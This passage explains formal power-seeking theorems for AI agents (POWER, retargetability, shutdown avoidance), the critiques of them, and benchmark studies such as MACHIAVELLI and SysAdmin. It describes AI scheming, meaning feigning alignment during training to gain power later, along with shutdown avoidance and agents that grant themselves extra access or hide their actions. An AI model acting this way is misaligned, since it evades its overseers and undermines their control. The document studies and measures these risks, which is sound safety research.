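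1. Choose a discount rate and a distribution of rewards.
2. Draw a reward for every state.
3. Find the optimal value of every state. A standard method, value iteration, starts with all values at zero and repeatedly replaces each one with the state's reward plus γ times the best expected value at the next step, until the values stop changing.
4. For each state, subtract its own reward and multiply by (1 − γ)/γ.
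5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and average the results for each state.
6. Do the whole calculation again with other discount rates and other reward distributions.

With 1,000 draws, the estimate for the second choice would typically be off by about 0.006. The third step takes longer for patient agents because each round of value iteration multiplies the error by γ. Reducing the error to 1% of its original size takes seven rounds when γ is 0.5 and about 460 when γ is 0.99.

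The last step matters because the size of a difference in POWER depends heavily on the distribution. If each ending gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, L has a POWER of 0.01 and the second choice has nearly three times as much. If the probability is 0.99, L has a POWER of 0.99 and the second choice has almost exactly 1. The second choice has more POWER in both cases because each ending is equally likely to be rewarded. But if L is the only rewarded ending in 90% of draws, and one of the other three is in the remaining 10%, L has a POWER of 0.9 and the second choice has 0.1.

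POWER also depends on what the tester counts as a state. Suppose L contains a light that the agent can leave on or off. If the tester counts "L with the light on" and "L with the light off" as two states with separate rewards, L's POWER rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022) estimated POWER in grid worlds, drawing the reward of each cell uniformly between 0 and 1. In a 3 × 3 grid where the agent can move or stay put, the centre has the most POWER because it gives the agent the most cells to choose from. For example, an extremely short-sighted agent, which cares only about where it will be at the next step, can choose from three cells in a corner, four at the middle of an edge and five in the centre, so its POWER is about 0.75, 0.80 and 0.83 respectively.

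In a maze with γ at 0.01, POWER was lowest at dead ends and highest at junctions, which all had about the same POWER. With γ at 0.99, it was concentrated near the middle of the maze, from which every cell could be reached within seven steps. The pattern was similar in an irregular grid of 220 cells.

These maps can make small differences look large. In an animation of the maze at increasing discount rates, each frame's colour scale runs from the lowest POWER in that frame to the highest, however close they are. Turner and colleagues prove that the POWER of two states differs by less than (1 − γ)/γ if an agent can step from either one to the other. This bound is about 0.01 when γ is 0.99, and the differences within the maze disappear as γ approaches 1. A patient agent gives up almost nothing by standing in a corner it can always walk back out of, so large differences in POWER come from moves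 it can't undo.

Harris and Suo also put two agents on one grid. Forbidding the agents from occupying the same cell increased conflict over which positions were valuable when the agents were far-sighted, but reduced it when they were short-sighted. Gladstone AI, which Harris co-founded, has released the code as POWERplay, a tool that can reproduce all of these maps.

### POWER for an agent that can't find the best policy

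The formula assumes that the agent always finds an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues give an example where this assumption is misleading. The agent starts with an astronomically large number of actions, half of which lead to a room on the left and half to a room on the right. In the left room, half of the actions lead to one ending and half to another. In the right room, one action leads to a third ending, one to a fourth, and all the others to a fifth.

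With uniform rewards and γ close to 1, the right room has more POWER than the left, 3/4 compared with 2/3. But an agent that learns by trying actions at random would almost never discover the right room's two special endings. For this agent, the right room has one usable ending, worth 1/2 on average, and the left room still has two.

Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER, which replaces the optimal policy with the one the agent would follow for each reward function. An agent that acts at random whatever its goal has a POWER of 1/2 at the start. If it learns to reach the three easy endings, its POWER rises to 3/4, and if it learns to reach all five, to 5/6. So an agent can gain power by learning, without moving to a different state. To use this version, the tester has to know what the agent would do for each goal, which is much harder to find out than the layout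 of the environment.

### Swapping rewards

The theorems are about which states have more POWER, and which actions are optimal, for *most* reward functions. Turner and colleagues prove them by swapping rewards between states.

Suppose the endings in the four-ending example have these rewards:

| | L | R1 | R2 | R3 | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Left |
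| L and R1 swapped | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Right |

The same swap turns any reward function that favours going left into one that favours going right. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, because repeating it restores the originals. Each reward function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so at least as many favour right as favour left.

The orbit of this reward function consists of all 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four endings. L gets the highest number in six of them, and an ending on the right gets it in the other 18. Swapping L's number with R1's in those six produces only six of the 18, and swapping it with R2's or R3's produces the other 12.

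*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives an example in which an agent can shut down or enter one of two rooms. Shutdown is worth 3, two states in the left room are worth 2 each, two states in the right room are worth 1 each, and everything else is worth nothing, so the agent should shut down. If shutdown swaps rewards with one of the two states in the right room, the agent should enter the right room instead. A swap with a state in the left room can likewise make the left room the best choice.

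Turner and colleagues say that going right is better than going left for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour right as strictly favour left. They apply the same definition to distributions over reward functions, which have orbits of their own. The definition is weaker than "most" suggests because it allows ties. If all four endings have the same reward, the orbit has one member, which favours neither side, and the condition still holds. To establish a real advantage, Turner and colleagues also show when the reverse statement is false, which means that in at least one orbit, strictly more members favour right than left.

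The count weights every member of the orbit equally. This is appropriate for a random-reward baseline that draws every reward independently from one distribution. Under that baseline, the 18 out of 24 is the agent's three-in-four chance of going right. But a designer who wants the agent to reach L does not choose a member of the orbit at random, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members may be much more likely in practice than others.

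Two statements can also each hold for most reward functions without both holding for most of them. Suppose an agent can turn left to one ending, go straight on to a choice of two, or turn right to a choice of three. If no two of the six rewards are equal, right beats straight on in 60% of the orbit, and straight on beats left in 67%. But both are true in only a third of the orbit.

### When the theorems apply

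Swapping rewards works only if the environment has the right kind of symmetry, and each theorem requires a different kind.

*Proposition 6.9* compares two actions, such as going left and going right. It uses the *visit distribution* of a policy, a list of how often the agent will visit each state, with later visits discounted by γ. The visit distributions available after going right must contain a copy of those available after going left. In other words, there must be a way to swap the labels of some pairs of states that turns every visit distribution on the left into one on the right. Two conclusions then hold at every discount rate, each with a condition of its own:

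- Going right leads to at least as much POWER for most bounded reward distributions, provided the agent can't get back to the start after going left.
- Going right is at least as likely to be optimal for most reward distributions, provided the agent can reach the states on either side only by going left or right at the start.

The four-ending example doesn't satisfy the proposition's main requirement. An agent that goes left is at L from the next step on, but one that goes right spends a step at the second choice first, so no relabelling makes their visits match. If we add a one-step corridor before L, the proposition applies, because swapping the corridor with the second choice, and L with R1, turns the route on the left into one of the routes on the right. The reverse statement is false because R2 and R3 are left over, and each can be the only best ending.

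*Theorem 6.13* does not require routes of matching length. It covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, so what happens on the way to an ending makes no difference. A policy's *recurrent state distribution* is the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. The theorem applies to two sets of these distributions if the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one and the states involved do not appear in any other recurrent state distribution that could be uniquely optimal. For most reward distributions, ending up in the larger set is then at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in the smaller one. The original four-ending example qualifies because the set of options for staying at R1, R2 or R3 forever contains a copy of staying at L forever.

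*Corollary 6.14* is the easiest to apply. If the agent can stay forever in a given state, and could instead stay forever in some other state, then for most reward distributions, ending up somewhere else is at least as likely to be optimal as staying in the given state. If there are at least three such states, the reverse is false. The agent may still pass through the given state, just as a robot that can stand still anywhere in a room may well walk through the exact centre but will usually not settle there. Shutdown is a special case because the agent can't leave, so it can avoid staying there only by never entering.

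Many choices satisfy none of these conditions. For example, one room might have two exits that always work, while another has ten exits that each drop the agent into a basement half the time. The exits and the basement make 13 possible endings. If only one ending is good, the room with ten exits is better in 11 of the 13 cases. If only one is bad, the room with two exits is better when the bad ending is the basement, and otherwise the rooms are equally good. Neither room is better for most reward functions in the sense of the theorems, and which has more POWER depends on the distribution over reward functions.

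*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) models choices as decision trees in which only the final outcome matters. It proves that in such trees, no measure of power that is useful for most goals can rank every possible pair of options. When an agent's options are unranked, an observer needs to know something about its goals to predict what it will do.

### Avoiding shutdown in Pac-Man

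Turner and colleagues apply the corollary to the video game Pac-Man, without its usual score. A ghost is just to the player's left. If the player goes left, the ghost kills it and the game stays forever on a "game over" screen that shows the final position. If it goes the other way, it can still reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. A player that maximises average reward therefore doesn't go left for most reward functions, even though most of them are nothing like the game's score.

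This result is about avoiding immediate death, which is different from wanting to survive. Each "game over" screen is a separate state because it shows where everything was when the player died. Suppose the ghosts always win eventually and there are 1,000 possible final screens, each equally likely to have the highest reward. The death on the left is the best ending for one in 1,000 reward functions. For the other 999, the player should avoid the ghost for now so that it can die somewhere else.

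The result also depends on treating the screens as different states. If the tester merged them into one, and the ghosts always won in the end, every policy, including one that goes left, would have the same average reward. The corollary wouldn't apply because there would be only one state the agent could stay in forever.

Modeling shutdown as a single state raises a similar question, because it leaves out goals that involve being shut down at a particular time or after a particular task. Most people would care whether an agent was switched off on Monday or on Friday after finishing its work, but both would be the same state in such a model.

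### A detour that gains POWER

Optimal agents do not always head for the states with the most POWER. Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2019), gives an example in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*. A student can go to college, which leads to a choice of two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third. Someone who has been to trade school can still go to college afterwards.

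Trade school keeps all three careers available, while college keeps only two. With uniform rewards for the careers and γ close to 1, trade school has a POWER of 3/4 and college has 2/3. But for two-thirds of reward functions, one of the college careers is the best, and going to trade school first would only delay it. Going straight to college is therefore better for most goals, even though it leads to less POWER. Turner and colleagues use an environment with the same numbers to prove that seeking POWER isn't always optimal for most reward functions.

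The theorems are consistent with this. Theorem 6.13 correctly implies that most students will end up in a college career, but it doesn't determine which route they will take. Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply because the route to college through trade school is a step longer than the direct one, so the visits don't match. At a fork where each action leads to a separate set of endings and one set contains a copy of the other, the two measures agree. The action with more endings leads to at least as much POWER for most reward distributions and is also optimal for most of them.

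Because POWER is an average, an action that leads to more POWER can also be favoured by fewer goals even without a detour. For example, suppose an agent chooses between two dead ends. The first gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, and the second always gives 0.3. The first has more POWER (0.4 compared with 0.3), but the second is the better choice 60% of the time. This can't happen if the reward for every ending is drawn independently from the same distribution, because all dead ends then have equal POWER.

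### Whether the agent was after POWER

An agent that goes right in the four-ending example isn't necessarily doing so *because* of POWER, even though the second choice has more POWER than L and going right is optimal for most reward functions. An agent whose goal is R2 has to go right to get there, and would do so even if R1 and R3 didn't exist.

The tester can check this by removing R1 and R3. The second choice then leads to a single ending, so its POWER falls to 1/2, the same as L's. An agent that wants R2 will still go right, while an agent that cares only about POWER no longer has a reason to. The tester can also keep the right side unchanged and replace L with another way to reach R2. If the agent still consistently goes right, it may value having a choice, unless swapping the two sides shows that it has a habit of going right.

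The student is a clearer case. Someone who has firmly decided on a college career gains nothing by going to trade school first, so a student who goes there anyway may be spending time to gain options they don't expect to use. Before concluding that they value options for their own sake, we would have to rule out that they enjoy trade school or haven't actually made up their mind.

An agent that doesn't yet know its next task has a reason to seek POWER. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that receives a series of randomly drawn tasks, with enough free time between them to travel anywhere. It should spend that time moving to the state with the most POWER, because it can expect to do best on the next task from there. POWER explains where this agent waits, but the agent seeks it only as a means to completing the next task.

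## Whether the theorems predict what trained agents do

The theorems about POWER describe optimal policies, but trained agents are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues left the extension to learned policies for future work. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition called *retargetability*. Roughly, a way of making decisions is retargetable if rearranging its settings can redirect its choice from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one.

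### The condition and the theorem

The simplest example is a version of Pac-Man with three endings: the ghost kills the player, the player eats a cherry, or the player eats an apple. The smaller set contains only death, and the larger set contains the two fruits. The settings are the utilities of the three endings. If death is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, a player that maximises utility lets the ghost catch it. Swapping death's utility with that of either fruit makes the player eat that fruit instead.

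In general, a procedure is n-retargetable from a set A to a set B if there are n ways of permuting its settings that meet three conditions:

1. Whenever the procedure favours A, each of the permutations makes it favour B.
2. The permuted settings are still ones that the procedure allows.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same settings, even if they start from different ones.

The theorem is that, in every orbit, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. This holds because each setting that favours A has n partners that favour B, and the third condition prevents two such settings from sharing a partner. Leaving out ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the orbit therefore favours B. This bound is 2/3 in the Pac-Man example and 3/4 in the four-ending example. Turner and colleagues had proved only that at least as many settings favour B as favour A, and had conjectured the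 stronger result.

The theorem covers many decision rules besides maximising. This table shows the probability that the player survives under four of them, for every arrangement of the same three utilities. The softmax rule uses β = 1, and the satisficer picks at random among the endings worth at least 3.

| Utility of death, cherry, apple | Maximiser | Minimiser | Softmax | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
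| 10, 5, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0, 10, 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |

The maximiser survives in four of the six arrangements, and so does the minimiser, which always seeks the worst ending. The satisficer favours survival in two arrangements and is indifferent in the other four. (Turner and Tadepalli's summary gives two-thirds for all four rules, which is wrong for the satisficer, but the theorem still holds because no arrangement makes it favour death.)

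### Procedures without a goal

Turner and Tadepalli point out that a player that ignores the utilities and picks one of the three endings at random also meets the condition. It survives two-thirds of the time whatever the settings are, so it never favours death and there is nothing to redirect. A program that always goes right in the four-ending example passes for the same reason, although changing the settings has no effect on it. A program that always chose death would fail.

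The random choice has to be between endings rather than actions. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random.

In the four-ending example, picking an ending at random and optimizing a random reward both lead right three times in four, so a tendency to go right can't show that an agent has a goal.

Changing the rewards is more informative. Suppose the tester assigns the highest reward to a randomly chosen ending five times, and the agent goes to that ending each time. An agent that picked endings at random would do this in about one in a thousand sets of five trials (1/4⁵), and so would an agent that always went to R2.

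For most trained agents, testing retargetability means training again with different rewards. Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process, which takes in a reward function and produces a policy. The finished policy usually doesn't take the reward function as an input, so changing the rewards afterwards has no effect on it. If newly trained agents follow the new rewards, this shows that training responds to rewards. Each agent may still have learned only a habit, such as turning left, so the tester also has to try it in new situations. Changing the goal is easier with a language model that receives it in a prompt, because the tester can change the prompt without retraining the model.

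### Actions, outcomes and better training

The prediction can reverse depending on what the settings apply to. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible actions. If rewards depend only on the first action, at least 80% of each orbit favours something other than going down, leaving out ties. But if every first action except going down kills the player, and rewards depend on where the player ends up, most rewards favour staying alive, and so going down. Which prediction to use depends on whether the agent chooses actions for their own sake or for their results.

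The outcome version also requires an agent that can reach the outcomes. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, could not learn to leave the game's first room, so rearranging the rewards would not send it elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores far more of the game. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training algorithms will be more retargetable, and that these algorithms will eventually produce agents that seek power in the real world for most reward functions they are trained on.

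However, the same flexibility makes it easier for designers to get the behaviour they want. An algorithm that can train an agent to reach any of the four endings can also train it to reach L. Whether better algorithms produce more power-seeking therefore depends on which rewards people choose and what agents learn from them.

### Equal weights for every permutation

Thorstad objects that permutations of a value function have no bearing on what any particular agent will do. An agent that values shutdown most will act on those values, not on a rearrangement of them. Thorstad suggests that the most natural way to connect permutations to behavior is to say that such an agent is lucky, because slightly different training would probably have given it one of the rearranged value functions.

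That claim is about training, and it doesn't follow from the theorems. Suppose designers want an agent to go to L, and training gives it that goal 90% of the time and a random member of the orbit otherwise. The agent then goes right in only 7.5% of cases (0.1 × 3/4). If training works half the time, the figure is 37.5%. Even these figures assume that failures are completely random, but a mouse that is trained with cheese and learns the wrong goal is more likely to chase yellow things than to swap the values it places on cheese and lampposts.

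Thorstad also considers replacing the single shutdown state with a large group of states called Dreamland. An agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave, and in each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. If we add ten such states behind L in the four-ending example, a randomly chosen favourite is on the right only 3/13 of the time, or 23%.

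If this prediction is correct, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If it's wrong because an agent would see the Dreamland states as much the same, then counting states doesn't show that agents avoid shutdown either. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second answer, which seems the better one. The count should include only outcomes that differ in terms of a trained agent's goals, and we can't read those from a map of the environment.

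### Goals that fit the training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) adds training to the argument. It defines the *training-compatible goal set* as the set of reward functions under which the agent's actions are optimal in every state it visited during training. It assumes that the agent learns one of these functions at random, each with equal probability.

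The agent then enters a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Training put no limits on the rewards for states the agent never visited, so rearranging those rewards gives another goal in the set. If carrying on lets the agent reach n states that it can keep returning to, then any goal that favours shutdown can be turned into one that favours carrying on by swapping the reward for shutdown with that of any of these states. Again leaving out ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90% when n is nine.

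The proof also requires a patient agent. It assumes that the agent receives the shutdown reward only once but can collect another state's reward repeatedly. A state counts towards n only if the agent's expected discounted number of visits to it is more than one. For a room ten steps away where the agent can stay forever, γ has to be above about 0.82.

Krakovna and Kramar also make the simplifying assumptions that the agent learns a goal at all, that there are finitely many states and actions, that no reward is negative, and that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it saw in training. The restriction on negative rewards matters a lot, because if every available room gave a penalty and shutdown gave zero, the agent would shut down.

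The most doubtful assumption is that an agent's rewards for unseen states are drawn at random, and the paper's own example shows why. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. This was the wrong goal, but if the agent's rewards for unseen states had been random, it would probably have headed for neither the coin nor the end. It seems to have applied something it learned in the old levels to the new ones.

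An agent like this might still avoid shutdown, because being switched off halfway would stop it from reaching the end. But that follows from the particular goal it learned, and we wouldn't expect it to avoid shutdown once it got there.

### The comparison with overfitting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) argues against this kind of reasoning more generally. It criticizes an argument by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith about *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power. According to that argument, training will probably produce a schemer, other things being equal, because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers that behave well in training. A schemer could do so with almost any long-term goal, while a model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals.

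Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. A function drawn at random from all those that fit the training problems would get about one in 19,999 of the remaining problems right, but in practice the networks do learn to add.

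Bad networks exist, even though ordinary training doesn't find them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that got almost everything right in training but did no better than chance on new examples. The weights of these networks were often close to those of the good networks, yet ordinary training still reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The answer then depends on how we divide the possibilities, as it did when we split an ending in two. Krakovna and Kramar's random draw is an assumption of this kind.

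The comparison shows that counting can badly mispredict what training produces, but not that training favours safe goals. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a later forum post, gives the general form of such arguments, in which the more numerous kind is more likely "absent any strong reason" to expect the other. We have such a reason to expect networks not to overfit, because they are biased towards simple functions that suit many real problems. The two sides disagree about whether there is also a strong reason to expect models not to scheme.

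Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the argument: there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously until somebody explains why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope answer that people once found the looser argument about overfitting persuasive too, and experiments refuted it. But overfitting is easy to detect by testing a network on new examples, and engineers spent decades discarding methods that failed. A schemer would, by definition, try to do well on such tests, so the success against overfitting is weaker evidence about scheming than it first appears.

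A defender of counting could count settings of a network's weights instead of functions. Many settings can produce the same function, so this count would reflect some of training's bias towards simple functions. This would be a better argument, but nobody knows how to calculate what share of the possible settings leads to scheming.

### Rewards and what a policy pursues

Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network contains a separate goal that training could select at random. In their view, a network learns many habits that depend on context, and "goal" is a label people give to some patterns in the resulting behaviour. Even an explicit objective inside a system may not describe what the system does. They imagine a hospital planner that generates many surgical plans and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it might pick one in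 which staff keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. That plan would exploit a weakness in the classifier, but the planner would not be pursuing fewer lawsuits in any flexible or dangerous way.

A trained agent may also pursue something other than the reward used in training. In the common *policy-gradient* methods, the reward helps determine how much each update makes an action more or less likely. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that the resulting policy won't necessarily try to maximise reward in new situations. They speculate that different rewards would still train different goals into an agent, in which case their theorem would apply to the training process as a whole.

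Turner has since become more critical of both papers. He says they mistakenly treat reward as what a trained agent pursues, the 2021 paper strongly and the 2022 paper to a lesser extent. He also now describes both as counting arguments that are irrelevant to predicting what training produces. He hasn't withdrawn the mathematics, and he still considers the 2022 results informative about agents that choose according to outcomes they care about. He doubts whether ordinary language-model training, with some human feedback, would produce such an agent by accident, but he still worries about people deliberately building agents and giving them large projects.

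Some arguments for expecting power-seeking don't depend on counting goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a policy that has acquired a broad, unwanted goal and expects a penalty for showing it. It therefore behaves well during training and earns high rewards, which reinforce the goal. After training, it pursues power more openly. This argument depends on the unwanted goal arising first. A policy that wanted to behave well would earn the same rewards, so we can't tell from reinforcement alone which of the two we will get.

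### Random desires without a bias towards power

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, and still finds only limited support for the claim that it would seek power. The agent assigns a number to each way the world could turn out, representing how much it desires that outcome. Before we know anything about the agent, we have the same expectation of how much it likes each outcome, and learning how much it likes one doesn't change what we expect about the others.

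In a one-off decision between two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the acts are. This can hold even if resources are useful for most goals, because Gallow's outcomes include everything about how the world turns out, such as how the agent got its resources and what it gave up for them. The agent may care about any of this. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of π may not want to stop calculating to acquire more computers.

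If an agent has three or more acts to choose from and its desires follow a normal distribution, it is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose two acts each have a guaranteed outcome and a third leads to one of two other outcomes, depending on a coin toss. The agent chooses each of the guaranteed outcomes about 35% of the time and the coin toss about 30%. The coin toss is worth the average of two random values, so it is less likely to be extremely good. Gallow notes that this bias could even make an agent less likely to choose survival, because a highly disruptive agent may leave more to chance by staying alive.

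Gallow also finds a bias towards preserving the agent's desires and a bias towards acts that offer more choices later. The second bias agrees with the result in the four-ending example. The disagreement is about what follows from it, because having more choices isn't the same as having more resources or more control over people.

An agent can also find something useful without pursuing it. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, given the time it would take and the risk of failure. Thorstad makes a similar point about robbing a bank. The money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but so would other people's welfare and the rule of law. The theorems would support a prediction of catastrophe only if agents wanted power enough to disempower humanity for it.

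### When power is worth the cost

Tarsney gives a partial defence. Suppose one option lets an agent bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that another option does, and some more. An agent with random goals is then strictly more likely to choose the first option. Survival fits this description if a surviving agent could do nothing and get the same result as if it were dead. Free information also fits, because the agent can always ignore it.

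These cases depend on describing outcomes without saying how the agent reached them. In Gallow's model, being alive and doing nothing is a different outcome from being dead, and the agent may prefer either. Tarsney's examples are also idealised because real options usually have drawbacks and rule something out.

If neither option includes the other, the choice may depend on the kind of goals the agent has. Suppose there are four outcomes. The first option lets the agent eliminate one outcome and get one of the remaining three at random. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to a half, leaving the others at one in six each. An agent that likes three of the outcomes equally and doesn't like the fourth will take the first option, which guarantees an outcome it likes, while the second gives it one only five times in six. An agent that likes only one outcome will take the second,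 because that gives it a one-in-two chance instead of one in three. Because of cases like this, no measure of power can rank every pair of options.

The prediction is clearer for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would help with almost every goal, so an agent might make large sacrifices or take large risks to get it. How much it would sacrifice or risk depends on what it already has. Suppose its best outcome is worth 0.8, its present prospects are worth 0.5, and a failed attempt would leave it with nothing. It should try if the chance of success is above 62.5%. If its present prospects are worth 0.75, it needs a chance of about 94%.

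An agent in a world with many powerful rivals may never get such an opportunity. Power also doesn't always come at someone else's expense. In Tarsney's example, some friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept whatever toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

Tarsney doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random goals, and allows that training may reliably make them uninterested in power. But Tarsney points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

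## Testing language-model agents for power-seeking

We can't tell from the theorems whether a particular language model seeks power, so researchers give models games to play or jobs to do and count how often they gain more control than they need. That count needs a baseline, and the main tests differ most in which one they use.

### Text games scored against a random agent

MACHIAVELLI, which Alexander Pan and colleagues released in 2023, is a set of 134 text games that work like choose-your-own-adventure books. The agent reads each scene and picks one of the listed actions. Labels on the scenes record four kinds of power: physical power, money, social influence, and influence over other characters' well-being. An agent's power score is its total over a playthrough, scaled so that an agent choosing actions at random averages 100.

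The benchmark therefore includes a step-by-step random-policy baseline. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reran it on ten of the 30 games that Pan and colleagues used for testing. In this table, points are a percentage of those available, and the other columns are scaled so that the random agent scores 100.

| Agent | Points | Power | Ethical violations | Harm to others' well-being |
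|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for reward | 29.7 | 163.7 | 162.1 | 176.6 |
| Trained for reward, with a penalty for harm | 27.7 | 106.3 | 105.7 | 106.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 12.8 | 101.0 | 103.6 | 97.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, told to be ethical | 12.4 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 100.6 |

The reward-trained agent practised each game for 50,000 steps, or about 500 playthroughs if a game lasts 100 scenes. Llama 2 had no practice and earned hardly more points than the random agent. Llama 2's power score of 101 is therefore weak evidence about its goals, because an agent that can't influence the story will score about 100 whatever its goals are.

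A score of 100 also doesn't mean an agent avoided power. Mujtaba and colleagues included an agent that could read the labels and used them to avoid one kind of behaviour at a time, which lowered its money score to 39 and its social-influence score to 31.

### The choice of games and the length of play

Pan and colleagues picked the 30 test games because reward-trained agents behaved badly in them. Critics object that the results therefore can't show that training for reward generally makes agents seek power. Selecting games this way resembles choosing a goal after seeing the behaviour. Suppose the power scores of reward-trained agents averaged 100 across all 134 games, with a standard deviation of 20. The 30 games with the highest scores would average about 127. A tester could avoid this problem by using all the games or a random sample.

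The selection matters less for an agent that wasn't used to make it, such as a newer language model. But the results still apply only to games in which earning points and doing harm tend to go together.

A separate problem is that the benchmark adds up power across scenes, so an agent can score higher just by staying in the story longer. If the random agent's totals are set at 100, an agent that made similar choices but played 60% more scenes would score about 160 on every measure. The reward-trained agent scores between 162 and 177 for power, violations and harm, which is roughly what longer playthroughs alone would produce.

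The agent with the penalty is some evidence against this explanation. It earned 93% as many points as the other reward-trained agent, with only 6% more power than the random one. If the two trained agents played for about the same number of scenes, length can't explain their difference in power. To check, the tester needs to report power per scene as well as the total.

Even a higher rate of power per scene may be a side effect of the route an agent takes to earn points. If a game gives points for becoming king, any agent that earns them will gain social influence. A random-reward baseline is missing. To build one, the tester could move the points to randomly chosen scenes and train new agents to collect them. If these agents also scored about 160, the extra power would come from the ability to reach distant scenes of almost any kind. If they scored about 100, it would come from what the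 original games reward.

### Newer models in the same games

Inspect Evals' *MACHIAVELLI*, a new version of the benchmark, reports results from June 2026 for three more recent models on all 30 test games. All scores, including the game score, which counts achievements, are scaled so that a random agent gets 100.

| Model | Game score | Power | Harm to others' well-being | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
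| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 134.4 | 99.0 | 101.6 | 92.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.6 | 94.4 | 90.6 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 121.8 | 101.1 | 100.0 | 93.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 unlocked a third more achievements than the random agent without gaining more power. This is better evidence than Llama 2's score of 101, because Sonnet's choices clearly affected the game.

None of the power scores is far from 100, and each model played each game only once. To tell whether 94.4 is unusually low, the tester needs to know how much a random agent's score varies. Pan and colleagues' scale is based on 1,000 random playthroughs, so the tester could draw one for each game, average them, and repeat the process many times to get a p-value.

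Two features of the set-up may also move scores towards 100. The models see only the current scene, so they can't carry out a plan that depends on remembering earlier scenes. And if a model doesn't give a valid answer, the program chooses an action at random.

A random baseline is less useful when almost any regular behaviour would beat it. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed models in a simulated world where they needed energy to survive. The models made long-distance movements more often than random baselines did, which the paper describes as a sign of goal-directed exploration. But a program that always walked in a straight line would also travel further than a random walker, which keeps doubling back. A better baseline would keep going in the same direction as often as the agent did, but ignore where the food was.

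The same models collected two to three times as much energy when they received the map as coordinates instead of as a picture made of text characters. The change of format presumably didn't strengthen any drive to survive, so a difference in the energy two models collect could also come from how well they read the map.

### Language models as system administrators

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven models in a more realistic job. Each model managed a Linux computer inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could do no outside damage. The tasks were ordinary maintenance, such as setting up secure logins or finding the process that used the most processor time. In one task, the model had to create an account called "auditor" that could only read log files. If the model also gave itself unrestricted access, that would count as power-seeking.

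Each run consisted of ten tasks in one continuous conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. The model could see the names of the remaining tasks and the results of automatic tests of its work. On every turn, it wrote a command and a short explanation of its reasoning.

Azarm and colleagues varied two statements in the instructions. One threatened to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests, and the other warned that somebody would review its work for shortcuts. This gave four conditions, and each model did ten runs per condition, for 7 × 4 × 10 × 10 = 2,800 tasks in total. A task counted whether or not the model solved it.

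Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked the records for five kinds of power-seeking by an agent: preserving itself, increasing its autonomy, acquiring resources, changing its environment without permission, and concealing what it did. Gemini flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks, or 1.82%.

| Condition | Flagged, out of 700 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither statement | 14 | 2.00% |
| Threat of termination | 7 | 1.00% |
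| Warning about review | 15 | 2.14% |
| Both | 15 | 2.14% |

The threat alone halved the rate, but the numbers are small. If 21 cases were equally likely to fall in either of two conditions, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 7 would happen about 19% of the time. Tasks in the same conversation also aren't independent, which further weakens the evidence.

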